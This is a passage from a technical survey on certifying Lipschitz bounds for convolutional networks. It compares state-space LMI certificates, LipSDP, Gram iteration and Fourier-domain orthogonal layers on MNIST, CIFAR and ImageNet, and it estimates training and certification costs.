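A state-space bound holds for every image size, so it is usually above the norm at any particular size. For the time-series kernel $(1,1)$ with zero padding and signals of length $N$, the norm is

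$$2\cos\frac{\pi}{2N+1},$$

while the bound is 2.

| Length $N$ | Norm for kernel $(1,1)$ | Norm for a 2×2 kernel of ones on $N\times N$ pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.618 | 2.618 |
| 4 | 1.879 | 3.532 |
| 32 | 1.998 | 3.991 |
| Bound for every size | 2 | 4 |

The gap shrinks as the inverse square of the length. In general, the norm approaches the peak of the kernel's frequency response as the image grows, a classical result on Toeplitz matrices that *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) applies to convolutions. The norm never exceeds that peak, because the matrix for a small image is part of the matrix for a larger one. The gap is therefore tiny for 3×3 kernels on images of 32×32 pixels or more, but it matters when the kernel is nearly as large as the image.

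With circular padding, the norm doesn't always increase with input size. The kernel $(1,-1)$ amplifies an alternating signal most, and such a signal fits around a circle only if its length is even. The norm is 2 at every even length but smaller at odd lengths, such as 1.732 at length 3. A norm computed for one circular size can be too small for another, but the state-space bound holds for every size.

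### Activations

The LMI knows only that each activation has a slope between 0 and 1. It contains no biases, so it cannot tell which neurons can be active together. Take two ReLU neurons in the network

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x.$$

Exactly one neuron is active at any $x\neq0$, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The weight matrices are $W_1=(1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(1,-1)$, and both the product bound and the semidefinite program give 2. The program cannot give less, because the same weights with a bias of 1 in each neuron give

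$$\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,1-x),$$

which has slope 2 between $-1$ and 1. Any certificate that ignores biases has to cover both networks.

The norm product also ignores that the activation slopes are never negative. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) names this as the main reason the bound is so conservative.

The cosine network shows how much damage the full-matrix multipliers in the original LipSDP paper, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), could do before Pauli and colleagues corrected the error. With $W_1=(-1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(-1,\;1)$, choose

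$$\Lambda=\begin{bmatrix}0.51&-0.5\\-0.5&0.51\end{bmatrix},\qquad X=W_2^\top W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Then $2\Lambda-X=0.02\,I$ and $-W_1^\top\Lambda=(0.01,\;0.01)$, so the LMI of the first layer reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho^2&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.02&0\\0.01&0&0.02\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

With full off-diagonal multiplier entries, the LipSDP condition holds for $\rho=0.1$, although the true constant is about 0.93. Replacing 0.51 by a number closer to 0.5 gives a false bound arbitrarily close to zero. The off-diagonal entries amount to assuming that two neurons with the same input change have the same output change, which is false if their biases differ. A LipSDP result is therefore a fair reference for other methods only if it uses diagonal multipliers.

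### Where convolutions meet fully connected layers

Gramlich and colleagues also bounded a whole network that classifies handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers with 9×9 and 5×5 kernels and five channels each, followed by fully connected layers with 50 and 10 neurons, with ReLU activations in between. After 14 epochs, it misclassified 0.88% of the test digits. LipSDP ran out of memory on this network, so they repeated the comparison on images reduced to 14×14 pixels.

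| Image size | Method | Bound | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 2-D state-space model | 23.9 | 82.7 s |
| 14×14 | LipSDP, unrolled | 12.0 | 334 s |
| 14×14 | Product of layer norms | 43.0 | 0.011 s |
| 28×28 | 2-D state-space model | 18.9 | 1,550 s |
| 28×28 | LipSDP, unrolled | Out of memory | |
| 28×28 | Product of layer norms | 47.3 | 0.59 s |

On the small images, the state-space bound is about twice as large as LipSDP's but took a quarter of the time to compute. On the full images, it is 2.5 times smaller than the norm product but took 26 minutes to compute.

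Gramlich and colleagues suggest two reasons for the factor of two. One is that the kernels are large relative to the image. The convolutions use no padding, so a 14×14 image shrinks to 6×6 and then 2×2 pixels. The state-space certificate covers the full output with zero padding, which would be 26×26 pixels after both layers, but the network keeps only 4 of these 676 pixels. With 28×28 images it keeps 256 of 1,600, which may be why the state-space bound does better there relative to the norm product.

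The other source of looseness is the step from the convolutions to the fully connected layers, where the gain matrix has to be the same at every pixel. For example, if a fully connected layer reads a single position after the time-series kernel $(1,1)$, the output is the sum of two inputs and the true Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$. The certified bound is 2, because the certificate must give every position the weight that this one needs. LipSDP on the unrolled network can weight each position separately. The compact realizations that Gramlich and colleagues used may also have contributed, since they were already loose for single layers.

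Cutting a large network into parts that fit in memory loosens the bound further. In the 2024 experiments with GLipSDP, the cut versions used the following numbers of parts:

| Network | GLipSDP | LipSDP on unrolled layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions with average pooling, three fully connected layers | 2 | 3 |
| Four convolutions, three fully connected layers | 4 | 6 |
| Six convolutions, two fully connected layers | 5 | Not possible |

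LipSDP requires splitting the network at every pooling layer because its conditions do not cover pooling. GLipSDP can keep a pooling layer in the same part as the surrounding convolutions.

For residual networks the difference can be much larger. In the same experiments, LipSDP bounded only the path that a residual layer adds to its input, and the bound for the whole layer was then 1 plus that number. For the layer $y=u-\max(0,u)$, this gives 2. The slope of $y$ is either 0 or 1, so the true constant is 1. The residual condition from the previous section proves 1 with $X_-=X=\Lambda=1$, since its matrix is then

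$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

One of the test networks has eight residual layers in a row. If each were like this one, multiplying their bounds of 2 would give an overall bound of 256 instead of 1.

### Nearly exact norms for single layers

For a single linear layer, other methods are much faster than a semidefinite program. With circular padding and stride 1, the layer's exact norm is the largest norm among its per-frequency matrices. Layers defined directly by their values at each frequency, such as those in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026), provide this norm with almost no extra computation.

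The norm is harder to compute when the padding is not circular. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews the common shortcuts and warns that treating a non-circular layer as circular can cause a large error. Another shortcut reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and computes that matrix's norm. For the kernel $(1,1)$ this gives $\sqrt2$, while the true norm approaches 2 as the input gets longer. To get a valid bound, the matrix norm must be multiplied by the square root of the number of kernel positions, because each input value appears in that many windows. The bound is then exactly 2 for this kernel, but it can be far too large for others.

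*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* introduced Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared singular values, which is at least as large as the largest singular value. Replacing $W$ by $W^\top W$ squares every singular value, so the largest one dominates the sum more. After $t$ steps, the bound is the $2^t$-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bounds after 0, 1 and 2 steps are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

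Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, extended the method to zero padding and stated that it converges quadratically. With the Frobenius norm, this is true only if one singular value is larger than all the others. For a 64×64 orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, the bounds are 8, 2.83, 1.68, 1.30 and so on, and the error eventually halves with each step. Ten steps still reduce the error to 0.2%.

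For zero padding, the method convolves the kernel with its own mirror image instead of squaring the large matrix, then sums the absolute values. For the time-series kernel $(1,1,-1)$, the absolute values sum to 3, which is the first bound. One convolution step gives the kernel $(-1,0,3,0,-1)$, whose absolute values sum to 5, so the second bound is $\sqrt5\approx2.236$. This already equals the value that the exact Lipschitz constant approaches as signals get longer.

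For the two-row kernel above, whose true gain is 4, the first three bounds are 8, 4.90 and 4.60. The compact state-space LMI certifies 5.66, so one step of this simple calculation gives a tighter bound. But a layer's norm contains no information about directions, so layer norms can bound a network's gain only through their product. For the digit network, Gramlich and colleagues multiplied exact layer norms and still got 1.8 to 2.5 times the joint bound.

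### Testing a bound from below

Random pairs of inputs usually give weak lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so it pays to search:

1. Start from a test input and compute the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives at that point.
2. Find the direction that the Jacobian amplifies most by power iteration. Stopping early does no harm here, since a smaller number is still a valid lower bound.
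3. Move the input by gradient ascent so that this amplification grows.
4. Repeat from many starting points, and keep the largest value.

If the search finds a lower bound that is 80% of the certified bound, the certified bound is at most 25% above the true Lipschitz constant. For the heartbeat networks trained with $\rho=50$, the empirical lower bound was a third of the certified bound, so the certified bound is at most about three times the true constant.

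A large gap alone doesn't show whether the search result or the certified bound is far from the true constant. For the two-neuron ReLU network, the search finds the true constant, 1, and the program returns 2, so the whole gap comes from the certificate. For the cosine network, the certified bound of 1 is only about 8% above the true constant, but a search confined to inputs between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ finds at most 0.13 because the function is steepest near $x=\pm1$, outside that range. A search that stays close to the training data can miss steep regions in the same way.

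Small images can also make a tight bound look loose. For signals of length 2, the gain of the kernel $(1,1)$ is at most 1.618, but the smallest bound that holds for all lengths is 2. A fair test of a state-space bound therefore needs large images, or a bound specific to the size in use.

A weak search can also fail to expose a wrong certificate. For example, searching only between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ would not refute the false bound of 0.1 for the cosine network, because the slope there stays below 0.07.

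According to *Towards evaluating lipschitz assessing*, researchers usually declare the method with the lowest upper bound the best, but this comparison doesn't show how close that bound is to the true constant. The paper proposes test networks whose constant is known in advance. The two-row kernel, with a gain of 4, and the ReLU network that computes $f(x)=x$, with a constant of 1, are small cases of this kind. Correct code should return a bound of about 5.66 for the kernel with the compact realization, 4 for the kernel with the redundant one, and 2 for the ReLU network.

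## Comparison with Fourier-domain orthogonal convolutions

Orthogonal layers are the main alternative to joint bounds. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) builds orthogonal convolutions with the same Cayley transform that LipKernel uses, but applies it separately at each frequency of the image. The resulting layer, which the LipKernel paper calls Orthogon, preserves norms exactly, whereas LipKernel only bounds them. However, Orthogon does not have short kernels or zero padding, and it restricts the image size.

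### One Cayley transform per frequency

With circular padding, the Fourier transform turns a convolution with $c$ input and $c$ output channels on an $n\times n$ image into $n^2$ separate $c\times c$ matrices. The layer computes its output in four steps.

1. Pad an unconstrained short kernel $W$ with zeros to the size of the image. Fourier-transform it and the input along both image directions.
2. At each frequency, form $A=\tilde W-\tilde W^*$, where $\tilde W$ is the transformed kernel and the star denotes the conjugate transpose.
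3. Multiply the transformed input at that frequency by $Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$.
4. Transform the result back.

Since $A^*=-A$, the eigenvalues of $A$ are imaginary numbers $i\alpha$, so $I+A$ is always invertible and the eigenvalues of $Q$ are $(1-i\alpha)/(1+i\alpha)$, which have absolute value 1. The matrix $Q$ is unitary, which is the complex version of orthogonal. The output is real because the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates, and the Cayley transform preserves this relation.

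If the layer has more output than input channels, it pads $\tilde W$ with zero columns and keeps the first $c_{\text{in}}$ columns of the result, so it still preserves every norm. If it has fewer output than input channels, it must shrink the norms of some inputs. For a stride of 2, Trockman and Kolter first stack each 2×2 patch into one vector, as the strided state-space model does.

A one-channel signal of length 4 shows the result. Let the free kernel have a single nonzero weight, $1/2$ on the previous input. Then $A=-i\sin\omega$ at frequency $\omega$, and

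$$Q=\frac{1+i\sin\omega}{1-i\sin\omega}.$$

At the four frequencies $0,\pi/2,\pi,3\pi/2$ this equals $1,i,1,-i$. Transforming back gives the kernel $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the layer's matrix is

$$\frac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&-1\\-1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&1\\1&1&-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has orthonormal rows, so all four of its singular values are 1. For 64 channels on a 32×32 image, all 65,536 singular values are also 1. Rounding has little effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, Trockman and Kolter measured ratios of output norm to input norm between 0.99999 and 1.00001.

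### Why the kernel fills the image

The free kernel in the example has one nonzero weight, but the finished kernel has four because of the inverse $(I+A)^{-1}$. The inverse of a short filter is usually a long one, just as $1/(1-x)$ expands into a series with infinitely many terms. On an infinitely long signal, the same formula puts a weight of 0.41 on the current input and weights of size 0.59, 0.24 and 0.10 on the inputs one, two and three steps away in either direction. Each further step multiplies the size by about 0.41, so the weights never reach zero. On a circle of length 4, the weights wrap around, and those that land on the same position add up to $\pm\tfrac12$.

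At another size there are two options, and neither keeps the trained layer intact.

- A user can keep the finished kernel. On a circle of length 8, the kernel $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ amplifies the frequency $3\pi/4$ by 1.31, and for long signals its gain approaches 1.33. Zero padding breaks the guarantee even at length 4, where the norm rises to about 1.15. A certificate that counts this layer as 1-Lipschitz is then wrong.
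- A user can keep the free kernel and repeat the four steps at the new size. The layer is orthogonal again, but it is a different layer. At length 8 the weight on the current input is $5/12$ instead of $1/2$.

A LipKernel layer avoids both problems, because its inequality holds for every image size and starts from zero padding.

### What a short filter must give up to preserve norms

With one channel, a short kernel cannot do better. Suppose a finite kernel $K$ preserves the norm at every frequency. Then the squared magnitude of its frequency response is 1 everywhere, which means that

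$$\sum_tK[t]K[t+m]=0\quad\text{for all }m\ne0.$$

Let $K[a]$ be the first nonzero entry and $K[b]$ the last. If $a\neq b$, the choice $m=b-a$ leaves only the nonzero term $K[a]K[b]$ in the sum. So $a=b$, and the kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to $1$ or $-1$. The filter can only delay its input and possibly flip its sign.

The argument also works for images. If the kernel entries are ordered row by row, the offset from the first nonzero entry to the last arises from no other pair, so their product would again have to be zero. A one-channel blur or edge detector therefore cannot be orthogonal at every size, but it can be 1-Lipschitz. For example, the averaging filter $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ satisfies the layer inequality and has norm 1, although it maps alternating signals to zero.

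With several channels, more interesting short orthogonal kernels exist. Take a symmetric matrix $N$ with $N^2=N$, which projects onto some combinations of channels, and set $K[0]=N$ and $K[1]=I-N$. For two channels and

$$N=\frac12\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

the mean of the two channels passes immediately and their difference passes one step later. The layer only delays part of the signal, so the norm stays the same. The method called BCOP, which Li, Haque and colleagues introduced in 2019, chains such two-entry kernels along both image directions and adds one orthogonal mixing of the channels. Its kernels stay short and are orthogonal on a circular image of any size, though the method does not reach every short orthogonal kernel.

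### The product over layers, and how Sandwich improves on it

An orthogonal layer has a norm of exactly 1. For a network of such layers with activations between them, the product of the norms, also 1, is generally only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For example, both layers of the rescaled cosine network from the first section are orthogonal, but the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/2.

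The GroupSort activation, unlike ReLU, preserves norms. If every layer has as many outputs as inputs, the derivative of an orthogonal GroupSort network is therefore an orthogonal matrix wherever it exists, and the bound of 1 is exact. Trockman and Kolter found GroupSort more effective than ReLU for their networks.

Wang and Manchester measured the loss on a small regression problem with ReLU networks. The networks had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters and had to fit a square wave that jumps between 0 and 1. A jump needs as steep a slope as the bound allows, so a good parameterization should use all of it. The table gives the largest amplification that a search found, as a share of the imposed bound:

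| Layer | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 77.2% | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Orthogonal | 74.1% | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.0% |

With the Lipschitz bound set to 1, each layer in all three networks came within about 1% of its own bound, so the gap between the AOL and orthogonal networks' Lipschitz constants and the bound of 1 arose from composing the layers. The product of the spectral norms of the Sandwich network's weight matrices is 65.9, although the network is 1-Lipschitz.

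Sandwich is the layer that Wang and Manchester derived from their direct parameterization. In the notation of the one-dimensional section, it is

$$h=\sqrt2\,U\Gamma\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top h_-+b\big),\qquad U^\top U+V^\top V=I,$$

where $h_-$ is the output of the layer before. Chaining two of these layers puts the factor $\sqrt2\,U\Gamma$ of one next to the factor $\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top$ of the next. Their product is the weight matrix of the fully connected formula. Each layer is 1-Lipschitz on its own, but the weights between two activations can have a norm well above 1.

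For a convolution, $U$ and $V$ become convolutions, and the layer computes them at each frequency:

1. Transform the input and the free parameters.
2. Apply the Cayley transform at every frequency, which gives complex matrices $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$ with $\tilde U^*\tilde U+\tilde V^*\tilde V=I$. Opposite frequencies are conjugates, so a 32×32 image needs 544 of these transforms instead of 1,024.
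3. Multiply the transformed input by $\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}\tilde V^*$.
4. Return to pixels, add the bias and apply the activation.
5. Transform again, multiply by $\sqrt2\,\tilde U\Gamma$, and return to pixels.

Because the activation acts on each pixel separately and the slope condition has one multiplier per channel, $\Gamma$ must be the same real diagonal matrix at all frequencies, while $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$ may vary with frequency.

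In Sandwich, the weight on differences after the activation is $2\Gamma\tilde U^*\tilde U\Gamma$, which is the gain matrix $X$ of the earlier sections, except that it depends on frequency. If a layer damps fine texture, $\tilde V$ is small and this weight is large at high frequencies, so the next layer has room to amplify fine texture. LipKernel lacks this freedom because it passes on one matrix $X$ for all frequencies. As in other Fourier constructions, however, Sandwich's filters cover the whole image, and its guarantee holds for circular padding at one image size. Pauli and colleagues point out that the published code also requires the image side to be a power of 2.

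### The comparison on handwritten digits

Pauli and colleagues compared LipKernel with Sandwich, Orthogon and AOL on the MNIST digits at 32×32 pixels. All networks used ReLU and trained for 20 epochs, and results are averaged over three random starts. The comparison used two architectures because AOL does not support strides and the Fourier layers require circular padding and image side lengths that are powers of 2.

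The strided network has two convolutions with 4×4 kernels, stride 2 and 16 and 32 channels, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 neurons. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three perturbation sizes $\varepsilon$, and all accuracies are percentages:

| ρ | Method | Test accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orthogon | 94.6 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
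| 1 | Sandwich | 97.3 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| 1 | LipKernel | 96.6 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 92.6 |
| 2 | Orthogon | 97.7 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| 2 | Sandwich | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| 2 | LipKernel | 98.2 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| 4 | Orthogon | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 88.6 |
| 4 | Sandwich | 99.3 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| 4 | LipKernel | 98.9 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

Sandwich beats LipKernel by 0.4 to 2.3 points in every column at every bound. Its frequency-dependent gain matrix could explain this, and so could the longer reach of its filters, since a LipKernel filter here covers only 4×4 pixels, but the experiment does not separate the two. LipKernel beats Orthogon in every column, by up to 4.3 points at $\rho=1$, but at $\rho=4$ by only 0.1 points in test accuracy and at the smallest radius. LipKernel's main advantage over both Fourier layers is speed after training, because it runs as an ordinary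 convolution.

The choice of ReLU probably favours LipKernel over Orthogon, because orthogonal layers work better with GroupSort. The effect may be small in such a shallow network. At $\rho=1$ the search found an amplification of 0.96 for Orthogon, 0.95 for LipKernel and 0.91 for Sandwich, so the orthogonal network came close to its bound.

The other architecture replaces the strides with 2×2 average pooling after each convolution:

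| ρ | Method | Test accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AOL | 88.7 | 85.5 | 81.7 | 77.2 |
| 1 | LipKernel | 91.7 | 88.0 | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| 2 | AOL | 93.0 | 89.9 | 85.9 | 80.4 |
| 2 | LipKernel | 94.9 | 91.1 | 85.4 | 77.8 |
| 4 | AOL | 95.9 | 92.4 | 86.2 | 76.3 |
| 4 | LipKernel | 97.1 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 75.7 |

Pauli and colleagues conclude from both comparisons that LipKernel is more accurate than Orthogon and AOL, and significantly more robust at the Lipschitz bounds $\rho=1$ and $\rho=2$. The table supports this for test accuracy and for the smallest radius. At $\varepsilon=108/255$, however, AOL is 2.6 points ahead at $\rho=2$ and 0.6 ahead at $\rho=4$, and the difference at $\rho=1$ is about ten images out of 10,000. Since $\rho$ acts like a temperature in training, a fairer comparison uses each method's best $\rho$ at each radius. LipKernel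 then leads by 1.3 points at 36/255 and by 1.0 at 72/255, and AOL leads by 2.6 at 108/255.

One possible reason is that the scores of the LipKernel network vary less than the bound allows. In the pooling network, the largest amplification found for LipKernel was 0.76, 1.31 and 2.46 at the bounds 1, 2 and 4, while AOL reached 0.93, 1.72 and 2.94. This would make the margins smaller than they could be, while the certificate is still computed with the full $\rho$.

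The paper also reports accuracy under attack at the much larger perturbation sizes 1, 2 and 3. At $\rho=4$, LipKernel falls behind Orthogon, with 49.6% against 56.0% at size 2. These results deserve little weight. The unconstrained version of the strided network, for which the search found an amplification of 222, still classifies 61.9% of the digits correctly at size 2 and 59.6% at size 3, and accuracy that barely falls as the allowed perturbation grows often means that the attack got stuck.

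### Newer orthogonal layers and the larger benchmarks

MNIST is an easy dataset. Researchers usually compare certified networks on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Two orthogonal layers from 2025 do well on both datasets, but only one keeps short kernels.

Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, extended BCOP to strided convolutions. If the stride equals the kernel width, the windows don't overlap, so applying any orthogonal matrix to each patch gives an orthogonal convolution. Their layer, AOC, convolves such an $s\times s$ kernel with a BCOP kernel of width $k+1-s$. This gives a single orthogonal $k\times k$ kernel with stride $s$, provided the number of channels between the two parts is chosen correctly.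 AOC also supports dilated, grouped and transposed convolutions. The proofs assume circular padding, but the kernel does not depend on the image size. The library *Orthogonium* (2026) includes these layers, and *LipSSD* (2026) uses them in an object detector.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, stayed in the Fourier domain. At each frequency their BRO layer uses

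$$Q=I-2V(V^*V)^{-1}V^*,$$

where $V$ has fewer columns than rows. This matrix flips the sign of every vector in the span of the columns of $V$ and leaves the vectors perpendicular to them alone, so it preserves norms. The inverse again spreads the kernel over the whole image. To reduce the wrap-around at the edges, the layer adds a border of zeros before the transform and cuts it off afterwards, which costs a little norm.

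The table shows results for these layers and for older ones, with certified accuracy at $\varepsilon=36/255$. All numbers are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Extra training images | Test accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Orthogon (large) | No | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL (large) | No | 71.6 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOC | No | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRO (large) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 |
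| CIFAR-10 | AOC | Yes | 85.3 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRO | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet | AOC | No | 42.1 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | BRO | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRO | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |

*LipNeXt* (2026) has since set new records on both datasets with networks of up to billions of parameters. It contains no convolutions, and its training updates orthogonal matrices directly within the set of orthogonal matrices.

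As on MNIST, AOL does well at large radii. At $\varepsilon=108/255$ on CIFAR-10, its large network certifies 49.0% of the images, against 42.5% for the large BRO network trained without extra images, although the AOL network's test accuracy is ten points lower.

Much of the progress in the table is not due to the layer. Boissin and colleagues raised BCOP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 64.3%, largely by enlarging the network from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters, which their faster implementation made feasible. Another of their networks, trained for accuracy, classifies 91.5% of the test images correctly, but its margins are too small to certify any of them at $\varepsilon=36/255$. Both networks are 1-Lipschitz and differ mainly in size and in the parameters of the loss.

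To test the layer's contribution more directly, Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of convolution into one architecture, with the same loss and the same four million generated training images. Certified accuracy at $\varepsilon=36/255$ on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, with BRO highest. Orthogon reached 77.7%, even though memory limits allowed only 6 Orthogon layers, against 12 for BRO. On ImageNet, their changes raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 37.6%. Their new loss function, which reduces the loss on images that already have large margins, contributed 1.3 points. A different way of shrinking the image contributed 0.5 points, as did the BRO layer.

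Neither paper's accuracy tables include LipKernel or any other state-space layer, and LipKernel's own image tests cover only the two small MNIST networks. The most similar layer in these tables is Sandwich, which Lai and colleagues list only for CIFAR-100 (100 classes). On that dataset, a Sandwich network with 26 million parameters has 46.3% test accuracy and 35.3% certified accuracy at $\varepsilon=36/255$, while the large BRO network, with 68 million parameters, has 54.3% and 40.2%. At $\varepsilon=108/255$ both have 20.3% certified accuracy. Wang and Manchester also report results for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). At the smallest radius, their Sandwich network with 39 million parameters has 24.7% certified accuracy, compared with 23.0% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters.

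The seven-layer comparison would be a natural test for LipKernel, since it holds the architecture, loss and data fixed. The gap between the best and worst layers was under two points, so if a state-space layer only matched the others, the case for it would rest on its speed and its independence from image size. AOC would be harder to beat on those grounds because it already has a short kernel and native strides. Boissin and colleagues also describe a way to use their method to make Sandwich convolutions scale, which could bring joint bounds to short kernels without a state-space model.

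## What it costs to train, run and certify

LipKernel's extra computation happens during training. Each step converts the free parameters into a kernel through a series of matrix factorisations, whose size depends on the number of channels and the kernel size but not on the image size. Fourier layers invert one smaller matrix per frequency, so their computation grows with the number of pixels.

### One training step

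The algorithm for the two-dimensional layer inverts or factorises eight matrices. For a 3×3 kernel, they have these numbers of rows:

| Matrices | Rows | 64 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_-$, $2\Gamma-J$ and $I+M$ | $c_{\text{in}}$, $c_{\text{out}}$, $c_{\text{out}}$ | 64 | 512 |
| $T_2$ | $c_{\text{in}}r_2$ | 128 | 1,024 |
| $T_1$ and $F_1$ | $c_{\text{out}}r_1$ | 128 | 1,024 |
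| $F_{\text{row}}$ and $S$ | $c_{\text{in}}(r_2+1)$ | 192 | 1,536 |

Factorising a matrix with $m$ rows takes on the order of $m^3$ multiplications. With $c$ input and $c$ output channels, factorising the eight matrices therefore takes about $81c^3$ multiplications, ignoring constant factors.

On a 32×32 image, a Fourier layer inverts 544 complex matrices with $c$ rows each. A complex multiplication takes four real ones, so the same rough count gives $2{,}176c^3$ real multiplications, or 27 times as many. The next table also gives the memory for these matrices, stored as 32-bit numbers, and the size of the semidefinite program (SDP) that would certify the same layer after training.

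| | 64 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Running the 3×3 convolution on one image | 38 million multiplications | 2.4 billion |
| LipKernel factorisations | 21 million | 11 billion |
| Fourier inverses | 570 million | 290 billion |
| Largest LipKernel matrix | 0.15 MB | 9.4 MB |
| One set of Fourier matrices | 18 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Unknowns in the SDP | 18,656 | 1.2 million |

As the number of channels grows, the SDP becomes impractical first. In each iteration, a general interior-point solver sets up a linear system with one row per unknown. Storing this system in 64-bit numbers takes 2.8 GB for 64 channels and 11 TB for 512.

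Training a Fourier layer requires storing more than one set of matrices, because computing gradients uses intermediate results. Ten 512-channel layers with two sets each would take 23 GB, nearly all the memory of a 24 GB graphics card. A similar memory limit allowed Lai and colleagues only 6 Orthogon layers, where 12 BRO layers fit.

LipKernel's matrices are small by comparison, but they must be processed in order. Each layer needs the previous layer's gain matrix, and most factorisations within a layer need the result of an earlier one. The 544 Fourier inverses are independent, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. The difference in training time is therefore smaller than the factor of 27. LipKernel may also need 64-bit arithmetic to keep its Cholesky factorisations from failing, which is much slower than 32-bit on many graphics processors.

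### Strides and small images

Convolutional networks usually widen as the image shrinks, which favours the Fourier layers. On a 4×4 image, these layers need only 12 inverses, or $48c^3$ multiplications, compared with LipKernel's $81c^3$. LipKernel's extra computation is also no longer negligible at this size. With 512 channels, its factorisations take as many multiplications as convolving 288 4×4 images, more than many training batches contain.

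Strides also narrow the gap between LipKernel and Sandwich. With stride 2, a LipKernel layer reads four stacked pixels at a time, so $F_{\text{row}}$ and $S$ have $6c$ rows instead of $3c$, and the total rises to $445c^3$. Sandwich also stacks the pixels, but it still inverts matrices with $c$ rows, and on a 32×32 image it needs only 144 frequencies, which takes $576c^3$.

Wang and Manchester tested a network with four 3×3 convolutions, the second and fourth with stride 2. In its largest version, the convolutions have 128, 128, 256 and 256 channels. On 32×32 images, the inverses for Sandwich take about 18 billion multiplications per training step. The same network built from LipKernel layers would need about 9 billion, so LipKernel's advantage shrinks from a factor of 27 to a factor of 2.

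### Measured training times

Pauli and colleagues report no training times for LipKernel, and times from their experiments would give little information about scaling because the matrices are small. In their strided MNIST network, the largest matrix the kernel formula has to factorise has 128 rows.

Wang and Manchester measured seconds per pass through the training data on an Nvidia A5000 graphics card for the other layers:

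| Dataset | Parameters | AOL | Orthogon | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3 million | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 million | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48 million | 73 | 55 | 78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 to 11 million | 62 | 57 | 60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37 to 43 million | 270 | 89 | 139 |

AOL needs no matrix inverses, but it is only slightly faster than Sandwich on CIFAR-100 and is the slowest of the three on Tiny-ImageNet. One likely reason is that AOL does not support strides, so all its convolutions run at full resolution.

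Convolutions are only part of the computation. With ordinary layers, the large CIFAR-100 network flattens its last image into 16,384 numbers and feeds them to 2,560 neurons. That weight matrix has 42 million entries, most of the network's 48 million parameters. The Cayley transform for a layer of that width inverts a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix, which takes about 17 billion multiplications, nearly as many as the inverses for all four Sandwich convolutions combined. A LipKernel network would need the same inverse, since its fully connected layers use the same formula.

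Total training time also depends on how many epochs each type of layer needs. Sandwich networks with large Lipschitz bounds got below an unconstrained network's final test error in less than half as many epochs.

A fair test of LipKernel would give each layer the same training time and compare the results. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, 2024) did this for older layers, with three time limits, four datasets and four network sizes. It also compared time and memory at inference, but it appeared before LipKernel and so does not include it.

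### Running the trained network

After training, LipKernel's matrices are no longer needed, and only an ordinary kernel remains. To measure the benefit, Pauli and colleagues timed LipKernel, Sandwich and Orthogon layers on a notebook with an i7 processor. The layers had random weights and stride 1, and each time is an average over ten initialisations. They varied the number of channels, the image size and the kernel size.

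| Layer | Fastest settings | Slowest settings |
|---|---|---|
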